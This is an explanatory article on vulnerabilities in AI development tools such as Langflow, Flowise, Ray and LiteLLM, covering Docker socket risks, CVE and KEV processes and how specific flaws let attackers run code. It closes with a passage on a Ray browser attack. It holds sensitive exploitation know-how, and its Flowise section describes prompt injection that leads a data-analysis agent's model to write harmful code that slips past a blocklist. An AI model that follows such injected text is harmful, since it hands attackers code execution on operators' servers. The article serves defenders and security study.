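# Vulnerable AI development tools: exposed orchestration services, container sockets and known flaws in machine-learning frameworks

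## AI development tools, containers and known vulnerabilities: the basics

AI development tools are programs for building and running applications based on large language models. Some let a developer assemble a chatbot from ready-made blocks, some forward questions to commercial models, and some run a downloaded model on a company's own graphics processors (GPUs). Most are web services that colleagues and other programs can use over a network, and many are also reachable from the internet. Researchers have found flaws in many of them that allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code of their choice on a machine over the network. Attackers use these flaws. Microsoft (2026) described three recent break-ins, at a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow document-search system and a Kestra workflow tool. The intruders sought credentials in all three and installed cryptocurrency miners in two.

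Operators usually run these tools in containers, which are partly isolated from the rest of the machine. A well-configured container confines the intruder after such a break-in, but configuration mistakes can let the intruder take control of the whole machine.

### One request through a small deployment

Suppose a company has an assistant that answers staff questions about internal documents. When an employee types a question, the browser sends it to an orchestration tool, software that connects models, data and other programs into a workflow. Langflow and Flowise are two popular examples. A developer has drawn the workflow in the tool as a diagram of connected boxes. One box searches a database for relevant passages, the next combines them with the question into a prompt, and another sends the prompt to a model.

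The prompt goes first to an AI gateway, a service that passes requests to several model providers and holds their keys. With a gateway such as LiteLLM, the company can give each team an internal "virtual key" with its own budget and keep the real keys, which the providers bill against, in one place. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes the steps in order. The gateway looks for the virtual key in a cache, then in a PostgreSQL database if the cache doesn't have it. It checks the key's budget, then applies rate limits for the server, the key, the user and the team. A router picks one of the available copies of the requested model and tries another if the call fails. If the whole group of copies is down, the router can fall back to a different group of models. The gateway then translates the request into the provider's format and sends it. It records the spending only after returning the response.

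If the company runs its own model, the gateway instead forwards the request to a model server, which is software such as vLLM or Ollama that loads a trained model and answers requests to it. The model server has already read the weights, the numbers that training produced, from storage into GPU memory. If the model is too large for one machine, or the company wants to process thousands of documents overnight, a framework such as Ray spreads the work across several machines in a compute cluster.

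Humboldt University in Berlin runs a similar system. In its published design, a program called Caddy receives all traffic and routes it. LiteLLM sits behind Caddy and checks keys against PostgreSQL. Several vLLM containers share a store of model files, and a manager program controls them through Docker's API. Caddy also has a separate route straight to the model servers, which bypasses LiteLLM and its key check. Small installations often develop such bypasses, and each one needs its own check.

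| Part | Examples | What an attacker can find there |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration tool | Langflow, Flowise | Credentials for every service the workflows use, often cloud accounts among them |
| AI gateway | LiteLLM | Keys for all the model providers, the gateway's master key, the database password |
| Database | PostgreSQL | Virtual keys, model settings, company documents |
| Model server | vLLM, Ollama | GPU time, model weights, users' prompts |
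| Compute cluster | Ray | Many GPUs at once, plus the code and data of every job |
| Model storage | Shared disk, cloud storage | Weights, including privately trained ones |

A stolen provider key works from anywhere until somebody revokes it, and the owner pays the bill. Hijacked GPUs are also immediately valuable to attackers. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) found servers running ComfyUI, an image-generation tool, that disclosed their exact graphics card and memory to anyone who queried them, so attackers can easily pick out the machines worth hijacking.

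Secrets stored in one part of a system can also give an intruder access to the next. At the LiteLLM gateway, the intruders that Microsoft tracked first read the process's environment, the list of settings a program receives when it starts, where operators commonly put keys. They found the database's address and password there, logged in, and copied the tables of model settings and virtual keys.

### Code execution as a feature

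Langflow's developers call their product a "code execution platform" on its *Security* page. Its editor lets a developer write Python inside a box of the workflow, because no vendor can foresee every data source or file format that a customer will want to connect. Custom code can handle whatever the ready-made boxes leave out. That code runs with full access to the server process, its files and its network, and Langflow does not isolate users who share one process from each other.

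Ray goes further, since its purpose is to run other people's code on many machines. Ray's *Security* page warns that it does not distinguish between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection" (a rootkit is malicious software that hides itself, and an S3 bucket is a store of files in Amazon's cloud). A cluster framework that rejected unfamiliar code would be useless to a researcher who writes new code every day.

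Login flaws are especially serious in orchestration tools. These tools already run code for their users, and often only a login check keeps strangers out, so a single flaw in that check can let an attacker run code. On an ordinary web shop, the attacker would have to find a bug that makes the software treat data as instructions. Microsoft assesses with high confidence that the Kestra intruders got in by bypassing the login, after which they could define a workflow like any other user and have Kestra run it.

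Many of these tools have had weak logins or none. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, trace this to a recurring pattern in AI serving software, where developers assume the network is trusted and leave the operator to isolate the software. A tool that accepts connections only from the laptop it runs on hardly needs a password, but the lack of one becomes a problem when someone moves the tool to a shared server. Ollama, for example, accepts connections only from its own machine until the operator follows the documented setup for several users, which opens it to every network the machine is on, according to Hammouchi and Lenzini. Hou and colleagues describe it less exactly as public by default. Each service opened this way adds to the attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can send input to a system.

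PyTorch, the library on which much machine-learning software is built, has functions that let several machines work on one model. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* states that they are for internal communication only. The *Security* page of vLLM, a model server that uses these functions, explains that they omit authorisation for the sake of speed and accept connections from anywhere. Traffic between vLLM's own machines is therefore insecure unless the operator isolates the network.

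There is a fair case for building software this way, because access checks slow down a cluster and one firewall can protect a dozen services. But it works only if operators know they must secure the tools themselves and do so, and the people who install them are often data scientists working to a deadline. Some developers have begun to take back part of this responsibility. Ray has offered token login since version 2.52.0, to be used alongside network isolation rather than in place of it. Langflow has changed its position more sharply. In an earlier version of the *Block custom components* page, its developers wrote that any ordinary user of a shared server could run code on it, and called this expected behaviour, "not a defect". According to the current page, from version 1.13.2 only administrators may write custom code unless the operator decides otherwise.

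### Containers, the Docker daemon and root

A container is a process that shares the kernel of its host machine but has its own restricted view of files, processes and network. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory and devices. Docker, the company behind the best-known container software, attributes the restrictions to several kernel features. Namespaces hide the processes of the host and other containers, and give each container its own network connections. Control groups limit memory, processor time and disk traffic, which stops one container from using up the resources others need but does not stop it from accessing their data. Capabilities divide up the powers of root, the account with full control of a Linux machine, and Docker withholds most of them by default. A process running as root inside a container can therefore do much less than root on the host.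 For example, it normally cannot load new code into the kernel.

All containers on a host share its kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a process escape from any of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds another barrier between the process and the host. By default, root inside a container also has the same user ID as root on the host. Docker can map it to an unprivileged account, but the operator must enable this.

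Even a container that an intruder cannot escape does not protect what the operator puts inside it. An intruder who gets in can take any provider keys stored in the container's environment. In the RAGFlow theft, the intruders did not need to escape the container. They altered the application's start-up so that it would copy each new provider key as somebody entered it.

The Docker daemon is the background service that creates and runs containers, and it runs as root unless the operator chooses "rootless" mode. Programs control it through the Docker socket, a local file at /run/docker.sock, according to the training site iximiuz Labs. File permissions determine who can use the socket. Access to it is close to root access on the host, because a user can have the daemon start a container that can change any file on the host. For this reason, Docker advises operators to let only trusted users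 control the daemon.

Operators nevertheless pass the socket into containers, usually because a program inside has to start or inspect other containers. The Kestra installation that Microsoft investigated was set up this way, and the intruders used the socket to read the environment settings of neighbouring containers. A privileged container, which runs with most of its restrictions switched off, weakens the barrier even without the socket.

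### From discovery to the KEV catalogue

A researcher who finds a vulnerability usually reports it privately to the developers, who get some time to write a patch. An authorised body assigns a CVE, the public identifier for one known vulnerability. That body can be the software's vendor, an open-source project, a bug-bounty company or a research group, according to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The assigning body first reserves the number, then publishes the record with a description and at least one public reference. The developers issue an advisory, a notice of which versions the flaw affects, what an attacker could do with it and which version fixes it.

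The timeline in Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow eval_custom_component_code Eval Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) starts with a report to Langflow's developers on 18 July 2025. The Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, asked for an update in September and for the fix in October, and wrote again in December. On 9 January 2026 it published the flaw as a "zero-day", a vulnerability that becomes public before a patch exists. The flaw was unauthenticated, meaning that an attacker needed no login, key or account.

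Developers and researchers can also disagree over whether a flaw exists. CIRCL's *ghsa-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) reproduces a record about running code through Ray's job interface. The record includes the vendor's reply that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. Both sides describe the software correctly but disagree about where people will run it.

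Most records carry a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) gives 9.6 to a flaw in Langflow's feature for sharing workflows by public link, which the developers fixed in version 1.9.2. The score is based on judgements that an attacker can reach the flaw over the network, that the attack is simple and needs no account, that a user has to take some action, that the damage can extend beyond the vulnerable program, and that the loss of secrecy, integrity and availability is high. The formula gives about 2.8 for ease of attack and about 6.0 for damage, adds the two, multiplies by 1.08 because the damage can spread, and rounds up. If the scorer had judged that no user action was needed, the score would have been 10. The calculation does not take into account whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

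The scores have also become patchier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to add its own score and product details to every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST could not keep up, even though it processed a record of nearly 42,000 in 2025. Since 15 April 2026, it has added details only to CVEs that meet its priority criteria, and it no longer routinely supplies a second score where the submitter has given one (NIST, 2026). An entry without a score or product details may therefore be one that NIST has not analysed.

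Attackers may exploit a vulnerability before it is patched, on the day it is announced, or never. CISA lists the vulnerabilities it knows have been exploited in its KEV catalogue. To be listed, a vulnerability needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update. Scanning for a flaw or publishing a demonstration does not count as exploitation, but failed attempts and attacks on decoys do, so a listing does not prove that anyone lost data. The catalogue also excludes configuration mistakes that have no CVE number, such as a Docker socket that an operator has passed into a container, however often attackers exploit them.

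CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 order to federal agencies, put exploited flaws ahead of high-scoring ones, citing a study in which attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. Attackers were using 42% of those on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. The figures cover all kinds of software and are several years old. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive, which ranks flaws by KEV status, the machine's exposure, how easily the attack can be automated and how much control an attacker would gain. The shortest deadline is three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. In some cases agencies must also check whether anyone got in before the patch, since patching does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

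### Exposed, vulnerable, compromised

News reports often blur the distinction between exposed, vulnerable and compromised services. An exposed service is one that people can reach from the internet. It is vulnerable if it also has a flaw or setting that an attacker could use, and compromised once an attacker has done so. In April 2025 Hou and colleagues found 155,423 exposed Ollama servers and 37,242 exposed copies of Open WebUI, a chat interface. When they sent requests without credentials to a sample of each, 309 of 384 Ollama servers answered, compared with two of 381 copies of Open WebUI. The risks were therefore very different, although both groups were exposed. These figures don't measure how many of the machines had been compromised.

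Five kinds of evidence help to fill in the rest:

- **Code and configuration analysis** answers what an attacker could do to a particular version in a particular setup. It cannot tell how many people run that setup.
- **Internet scans** answer how many services are exposed and, where the scanner can read a version number or test for a login, how many look vulnerable.
- **Decoy servers**, or honeypots, are machines that researchers put online for attackers to find, so as to record what they try and how soon. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy caught a program for harvesting cloud credentials, sent from three sources, without running any of it. Whether it would have worked on a real company's server is beyond what a decoy can show.
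- **Incident reports** answer what happened on real systems, though often with gaps. Microsoft had recordings of activity on the RAGFlow server and was highly confident that the intruders came in through the exposed application, yet it had low confidence about which flaw they used.
- **Vulnerability catalogues** supply dates: when a flaw became public, when a fix appeared and when CISA listed it as exploited. From these one can estimate how long a known flaw stays useful to attackers.

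## Code analysis: how a web request becomes running code in Langflow and Flowise

Langflow's source code is public, so a researcher can trace a request through it without touching anyone's server. Researchers at the security company Horizon3 did this in early 2025. They knew that Langflow, by design, lets anyone with an account run Python on the server. They wanted to find out what someone without an account could do when the operator had turned the login on. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) reports that it took them a few minutes to find a suspicious endpoint, which is an address where a web service accepts one kind of request. This endpoint ran Python code from anyone who sent it.

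This flaw is CVE-2025-3248. Researchers have since found other ways into Langflow, several of which lead to the same endpoint or the Python function behind it.

### Checking code by running it

The endpoint helped people who write custom components, the boxes of a Langflow workflow that contain the user's own Python. It received a component's code and replied with any errors. The server looked for errors in three steps:

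1. It parsed the text into a syntax tree, a structured version of the program, and picked out the import statements and function definitions.
2. It tried to import every module that the code mentioned, to see whether the module existed.
3. It compiled the function definitions and gave them to `exec`, a built-in Python function that runs whatever code it receives.

Importing a module runs its code, so even the import check carried some risk. Horizon3 found no way to exploit it, because an attacker would first have had to place a file in a folder where Python looks for modules.

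Langflow's function check can run an attacker's code even if nothing ever calls the function. When Python runs a function definition, it stores the function under its name and doesn't run the body until something calls it. Langflow's developers seem to have relied on this. But Python evaluates some other parts of the definition immediately. One is a default argument, the value a function uses when the caller supplies none. If a programmer sets today's date as the default, Python looks up the date once, when it runs the definition, and reuses it from then on. Another is a decorator, a line above the function that wraps it in extra behaviour, such as a login check. Python allows any expression in either place, including one that starts another program, so an attacker could put code there and the server would run it during the check.

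Parsing alone would have caught syntax errors without running any code, but not errors that appear only when Python evaluates the definition, such as an undefined decorator. The developers may have wanted to catch those too.

Langflow uses a web framework called FastAPI, in which developers set the login requirement separately for each endpoint. They had not set one for the code checker, so it was open to everyone even if an operator had set a password for Langflow. Submitted code ran with the same permissions as the Langflow process. Sunkavally showed that it could reveal the username and password of Langflow's superuser, the account that administers the whole installation.

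Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291* traces public knowledge of the problem to 2023, when a GitHub user described the default-argument route in an open issue. Another user proposed a fix the following year, but it was not adopted because it would have broken existing features.

In version 1.3.0 the developers added the missing login requirement but left the rest of the check unchanged. Sunkavally pointed out that an ordinary user could still gain superuser powers through the endpoint, but thought this made little difference because such users could run code on the server anyway. IBM, which now owns Langflow and handles its vulnerability reports, later listed the same behaviour as a separate vulnerability, CVE-2026-8481, with a severity score of 9.9. According to IBM's description in Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), any logged-in user could run operating-system commands through the endpoint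 up to version 1.10.0.

### Code from visitors to a public flow

Langflow users can make a workflow, called a flow, public and share a link to it. Anyone with the link can then chat with the flow without an account, so the endpoint that prepares a public flow for a visitor cannot require a login.

A saved flow is a structured text file that contains the Python code defining each box. To build the flow, the server runs the code for each box. Logged-in developers have a similar endpoint that also accepts an edited copy of the flow, so they can test changes before saving them. If the request contains no copy, the server loads the saved flow from its database.

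The public endpoint also accepted an edited copy of the flow, so a stranger could put their own Python in one of the boxes and the server would build that version instead of the saved one. The code ran during the build, so the flow didn't have to work. The finder of this flaw, CVE-2026-33017, wrote on HackerNoon that they started from the patch for CVE-2025-3248 and looked for other places where outside input reached `exec`. In tests on version 1.7.3, the attack worked all six times.

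The attacker needed the identifier of a public flow, which anyone can read from a shared link. Requiring a login, the fix for CVE-2025-3248, would have disabled public flows. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, instead recommends removing the option to send an edited flow, so that visitors can run only what is stored in the database.

OSV lists 1.8.1 as the last vulnerable version, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD, 2026) includes every version before 1.9.0. Upgrading to 1.9.0 was not enough, because according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-48519*, strangers could run Python through the same endpoint and the same code field in a flow's boxes in all versions before 1.9.2.

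Langflow has other endpoints that are public on purpose. One uses Agent-to-Agent, a protocol that lets AI agents call each other. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that this endpoint did not adequately restrict running code, so a stranger could also run code through it (CVE-2026-19286). The flaw affected only servers whose operators had turned the protocol on and published an agent that required no login.

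### Code from a logged-in user's browser

An attacker without a login can also use another person's by exploiting CVE-2025-34291. The attack works through the browser of a logged-in Langflow user, who only has to open a malicious web page.

A browser stores each site's cookies and attaches them to requests to that site, which is how the site recognises a logged-in user. A page on one site can make the browser send requests to another, so browsers apply two restrictions. A setting on each cookie determines whether the browser attaches it to requests that other sites start, and a page cannot read another site's reply unless that site permits it. Langflow permitted every site to read its replies, and it issued one cookie that browsers would attach to requests from any site.

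That cookie contained a refresh token, which lasts up to a week and is used to get new access tokens without another login. If a developer who is logged in to Langflow opens the malicious page, the page makes the browser contact Langflow's refresh endpoint, and the browser attaches the cookie. The endpoint requires no other proof of identity, so it returns a new access token, which the page reads. The page uses this token to send Python to the code-validation endpoint, which runs it. In Obsidian Security's demonstration, this took a few seconds.

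None of these settings looked alarming by itself. Browsers did not attach Langflow's main login cookie to cross-site requests, and since version 1.5 most endpoints had required a key or token that browsers do not send automatically. The refresh endpoint did not require one, and it did not check which site a request came from.

The attack also works on servers that nobody can reach from the internet, because the requests come from a browser inside the company's network. A firewall that blocks outside traffic does not stop it, and an internet scan does not detect these servers.

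The developers needed several attempts to fix this. They first changed Langflow's interface code, which had no effect on a cookie that only the server can configure. Version 1.6.0 let operators restrict which sites could read replies but kept the permissive default, and Obsidian Security found version 1.6.9 still fully exploitable with default settings. The developers planned safer defaults for version 1.7. Obsidian Security suspects that they hesitated because stricter settings could break installations whose interface and server run at different addresses. That concern is valid, but operators with such installations could have relaxed the setting themselves.

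Encrypting stored credentials offers little protection once an intruder can run code on the server. Langflow encrypts the passwords and provider keys in its database, but the server must be able to decrypt them to use them, so the intruder can too.

### A file name that leads out of its folder

CVE-2026-5027 is a path traversal flaw in Langflow's file upload. Langflow used the file name in the request to decide where to save the file. By repeating `../`, the notation for "the folder above", in that name, an attacker could save a file anywhere the Langflow process had permission to write. The server should have removed this notation or checked that the final location was still inside the upload folder.

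An attacker who can write files to a server may be able to run code by adding or replacing a file that the server will eventually run, such as one of its own modules, a start-up script or a scheduled task, and then waiting. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, classifies the flaw as providing remote code execution. When Horizon3 examined the import check, it had no way to place a file where Python looks for modules, and a flaw of this kind could also provide one.

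An attacker needs an account only if the Langflow installation has its login enabled. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5027* (2026) reproduces the official record, which scores the flaw 8.8 on the assumption that the attacker has an ordinary user's account. The same formula gives 9.8 if no account is needed and the other ratings stay the same. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told The Stack (2026) that a single request without credentials was enough, because Langflow came with its login disabled.

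### Automatic login as superuser

When the LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN setting is on, Langflow logs users in as superusers without asking for a password, which is convenient on a developer's own laptop. Its description in the source code warns that it "should only be used in development environments", but The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) notes that it was on by default up to version 1.12.8.

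IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) describes an auto-login endpoint that issued a superuser token, valid for 365 days, to any caller who could reach it over the network. IBM registered this behaviour as CVE-2026-9103. A token collected while automatic login was on might have worked for months after an operator turned the setting off, unless the operator also revoked the token.

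An attacker could use the token at the code-validation endpoint to run Python. IBM gave this combination a third number, CVE-2026-9198, and a score of 9.8. Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, warned in *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) that attackers were using it. The three CVE numbers cover two behaviours and their combination, so counting Langflow's CVEs overstates the number of separate mistakes.

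IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) recommends version 1.10.1 as the fix for the chain and lists no workaround. It does not explain what changed in that version, and automatic login stayed on by default for several more releases. According to IBM, the chain worked only where automatic login was on, so turning it off would have blocked the first step, but any user with an account could still have run code.

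Automatic login probably also explains CVE-2026-0768, although its finders do not mention it. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attacker running code through the validation endpoint without a login. MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, gives the affected version as 1.4.2, released after the developers had put that endpoint behind a login. Either the login requirement had a gap or the test server logged in anyone automatically, and the second explanation fits what IBM later confirmed about the default. A related flaw, CVE-2026-0770, concerns another field of the same request, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0770* (2026).

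The attacker's code ran as root in both of these cases, but as an ordinary user in the tests of the public-flow flaw. Whichever flaw is exploited, submitted code runs with the privileges of the account the operator used to start Langflow. If Langflow runs in a container, code running as root has root privileges only inside that container.

It is unclear how many exposed servers had automatic login on. Sunkavally wrote in 2025 that most Langflow servers on the internet required a login, but Sherlock described servers running with their default settings.

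Version 1.13 turned automatic login off by default. The Hacker News advises existing users, some of whom have never had a password, to prepare their accounts for password sign-in before they upgrade. The new default does not protect operators who turn automatic login back on to avoid this work.

### The October 2026 flaws and the tool list

IBM disclosed two more flaws at the end of October 2026. Both score 9.8, can be exploited without an account and affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. IBM describes them only briefly. It attributes CVE-2026-93680 to improper authentication, which lets an attacker bypass security restrictions, and CVE-2026-110186 to improper control of code generation, which lets an attacker run code.

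We know more about the authentication bypass because somebody has written a module for it in Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools. The module uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which AI applications find and use outside tools. Langflow can use MCP to offer its flows as tools. The Hacker News reports that the module connects to a server's MCP endpoint without credentials, starts a session and lists the available tools, but does not run any code. Its author tested it on Langflow 1.8.4 with automatic login on, and lists versions 1.5.0 to 1.11.4 as affected, a narrower range than IBM gives.

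IBM also says that one flaw in the bulletin allows code execution through MCP "tool enumeration", the listing of tools, and that another is "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". It does not say which CVE numbers these descriptions refer to. The first description fits CVE-2026-110186, the only one of the bulletin's four flaws that lets someone without an account run code. But the Metasploit module lists tools under the other CVE number, so the two flaws may overlap. IBM does not say whether turning off automatic login protects a server, and an operator should not rely on it.

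Langflow's MCP endpoints had failed to check logins before. IBM described anonymous callers using tools with a superuser's powers (CVE-2026-7663) in projects whose login relied on something other than an API key. GCVE's *CVE-2026-8446* (2026) records another bypass, in an MCP feature that is on by default. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* describes a third case. The server's list of login modes that required an API key omitted the default mode, "none", so callers without a key became the superuser. IBM calls this an incomplete fix of an earlier problem.

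| Flaw in Langflow | Entry point | Missing check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code-validation endpoint | Login | A stranger's Python runs while the server checks it |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Build endpoint for public flows | Whether the flow came from the database | A stranger's Python runs while the server builds the flow |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Refresh endpoint, through a user's browser | Which site started the request | A malicious page gets the user's token, then runs code through the validation endpoint |
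| CVE-2026-5027 | File upload | Whether the file stays in its folder | The attacker writes files anywhere Langflow can, which can lead to code execution |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic-login endpoint | Any proof of identity | The attacker gets a superuser token, then runs code through the validation endpoint |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Code-validation endpoint | Safety of the submitted code; login also absent, probably through automatic login | Code runs as root |
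| CVE-2026-93680 | MCP endpoint, in the public demonstration | Login | The attacker gets past access restrictions and can list tools |
| CVE-2026-110186 | Possibly the MCP tool list | IBM gives no detail | A stranger's code runs |

### Many routes to one function

Most of these attacks end in `exec` or a similar function. The developers usually responded by adding a check to the route that a researcher had reported, but left that function unchanged. Each new feature that handled flows or components could then open another route to it, which the feature's developer had to remember to protect.

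This also happened with the settings meant to restrict custom code. One setting reserves custom components for administrators. IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to remote code execution due to authorization policy bypass* describes how the endpoint for custom components enforced this rule, but the endpoint for building flows accepted the same code inside a flow without checking the setting. Another setting forbids custom components entirely. According to IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities*, the other components that run code checked this policy first, but PythonFunction did not.

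These gaps are arguably worse than an open default. Operators who leave automatic login on can find the warning in the source code, but those who have set the restriction have every reason to believe that ordinary users cannot run code.

A more thorough repair would put the check in the function itself, so that every route has to pass it, or run submitted code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can reach. Obsidian Security reported in 2025 that Langflow's developers were working on a sandbox for the validation endpoint. According to IBM's description, the endpoint still had none in version 1.10.0. A strict sandbox would also block many of the outside connections that custom components are meant to make.

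The long list of flaws does not prove that Langflow is more carelessly written than its competitors. Its code is open and popular, and the first widely exploited flaw gave researchers a pattern to search for. IBM published records for 29 other Langflow flaws on 29 October 2026 alone, which suggests a systematic review as much as a sudden decline in quality. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) describes a further flaw in version 1.13.0, which mixes up the storage areas of users and flows so that someone with an account can read or alter data they should not have access to.

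### Flowise and code written by a model

The attacker supplies the code or the file in all the Langflow attacks so far, but in Flowise, an attacker could get code onto the server by writing ordinary text. The flaw, CVE-2026-70477, is in the CSV Agent, which answers questions about tables of data. A language model is unreliable at adding up ten thousand rows, so the agent has the model write a short Python program to do it. Flowise runs the program and uses the result in its answer.

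BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026) describes how an attacker without a login can run code on a Flowise server. The attacker uses prompt injection, putting text into a conversation that leads the model to write a harmful program. Flowise checks the program against a blocklist of forbidden code and, if it passes, runs it in Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside JavaScript programs. When a web page uses Pyodide, the browser confines it, but Flowise runs it on the server without a proper sandbox. The program therefore has the powers of the Flowise service account and can reach its files and secrets. The flaw affects versions up to 3.1.2.

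The blocklist failed because it checked only the program's text. Python offers many ways to write the same operation, and a program can assemble the name of a forbidden function as it runs, after the check is over. An attacker needs to find only one variant that the blocklist's author missed. A much stricter list would not have helped, since a data analysis agent has to accept a wide range of ordinary Python. A sandbox avoids the problem because it limits what a program can do, however it is written.

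Langflow has had a similar problem with a blocklist. To use MCP tools, Langflow can start other programs on its own machine and pass them environment settings, and the blocklist is meant to exclude dangerous ones. OSV's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026) records that the list omitted three settings that change how the command shell behaves, and that a stranger could use them to run code.

Allowlists, which permit only what is on them, are usually safer, but they too can miss something. Langflow's Python Interpreter component was meant to limit submitted code to a short list of modules, by default only the one for mathematics. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* explains that Python gives its built-in functions to any code that `exec` runs, unless the programmer withholds them. Those functions can open files and import further modules,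 so submitted code could reach everything the list was supposed to exclude, and with automatic login on, anyone could submit it.

An attack that goes through a model is less predictable, because the model may refuse or write a program that fails. The Zero Day Initiative nevertheless gave the Flowise flaw a score of 9.8 and rated the attack as simple. That seems reasonable for a public chatbot, where an attacker can rephrase the request repeatedly, though BugsToday gives no figures on how often models comply.

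Langflow's Agentic Assistant, which has a model write new components, has the same weakness. Averlon's *CVE-2026-33873* describes how, before version 1.9.0, the server ran the model's Python to validate it. The same mistake caused CVE-2025-3248, but here the code came from a model rather than a stranger, and the attacker needed access to the assistant. Langflow also scans code for security problems, but IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* reports weaknesses in the scanning and validation that let logged-in users run code in versions up to 1.10.3. The October 2026 bulletin includes another flaw in the assistant, CVE-2026-110193, which lets a user with a low-privileged account have it produce a component that runs operating-system commands on the server.

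## Code analysis: Ray, model servers and AI gateways

Most of the Langflow flaws resulted from a missing check, which the developers could add once someone reported it. Ray's best-known flaw, the lack of any login until late 2025, is harder to classify because its maintainers regarded it as part of the design. Many model servers exchange messages in a format that can carry instructions, so a server may run an attacker's code just by reading a message.

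### What Ray's job interface accepts

A researcher who wants to train a model on a Ray cluster sends it a job, which consists of a command and any code files the command needs. Ray picks a machine and runs the command there. The job interface shares a port, 8265 by default, with the Ray dashboard, a web page that shows what the cluster is doing. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* notes that Ray runs jobs of any kind, including ordinary shell commands.

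Ray does not check who submits a job, a flaw tracked as CVE-2023-48022. Anyone who can reach the port can run code on the cluster. Attackers use the interface the same way researchers do, so a filter has no malformed request to detect. Because the flaw is a missing check, there is also no faulty line of code for a developer to correct.

Closing the job interface alone would not have been enough. Ray's *Security* page lists other routes to the same result, including the dashboard's other functions and Ray Client, which connects a developer's Python session to the cluster. Ray also does not isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other, so an intruder's job runs alongside everyone else's.

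### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In 2023 the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four of them by version 2.8.1 but declined to treat the fifth, the missing login, as a flaw. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains that the company places the security boundary around the cluster and makes the operator responsible for keeping untrusted machines outside it. One of the four fixed bugs let a malformed web address run code through the dashboard, but anyone who could send the dashboard that address could already run the same code by submitting it as a job.

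Anyscale had also considered adding a login but decided against it, fearing that users would rely on it and neglect network security. It acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login anyway, as a second layer of protection.

The argument about privileges is sound, because the Langflow flaws gave strangers powers that the developers had reserved for users with an account, whereas Ray reserved none. But the argument only helps operators who run Ray on a controlled network, and Oligo Security found that published instructions led some of them to do the opposite. Deployment templates on GitHub set the dashboard to accept connections on every network interface, and Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, encouraged people to expose it. The industry experts Oligo consulted had never heard of the job interface. When Oligo reported that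 attackers were already using it, Anyscale described the affected clusters as "misconfigured". Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* announced a tool that lets operators check whether their ports are open.

Many companies look for vulnerable software with scanners that compare their installed packages with a database of known flaws. Oligo Security also argued that these scanners tend to skip a CVE marked "disputed", and it found that OSV, a vulnerability database run by Google, did not contain this one. It called the result a "shadow vulnerability". Oligo Security sells a product that monitors software while it runs, so it has a commercial interest in showing that scanners miss flaws.

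The databases' dates support the complaint, however. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) comes from the reviewed part of GitHub's advisory database, and GitHub reviewed the entry only on 30 September 2025, 22 months after publication. *Bug 2387122 (CVE-2023-48022)* (2025), an internal tracking entry at the software company Red Hat, dates from August 2025. A security team that relied on either source could have run an open Ray cluster for well over a year without a warning.

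Scanners can now find the flaw, but not reliably. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in GitLab's scanner database, scores it 9.8 and states that no solution is available. Both GitLab and OSV list 2.49.2 as the last affected version, probably because it was the newest release when somebody reviewed the entry. Ray 2.50 and 2.51 also had no login, so a scanner that follows these entries would not flag a Ray 2.51 cluster that is open to the internet. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) is still marked "disputed".

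A version number describes this problem poorly because the same release is reasonably safe on an isolated network and exposed to attack on a public one. A package scanner cannot detect the difference, but a warning would still have prompted operators to check. Oligo Security has the stronger practical argument, and Anyscale has since moved towards its position. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025), Emre Saglam of Anyscale called the lack of a login "a missing layer" and wrote that network protection alone was not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted clusters.

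### Reaching a private cluster through a browser

An outsider could use CVE-2025-62593 to reach a Ray installation that accepts connections only from the developer's own laptop, even though that setup seems to meet Anyscale's condition. This is possible because the laptop's browser runs code from every website the developer visits.

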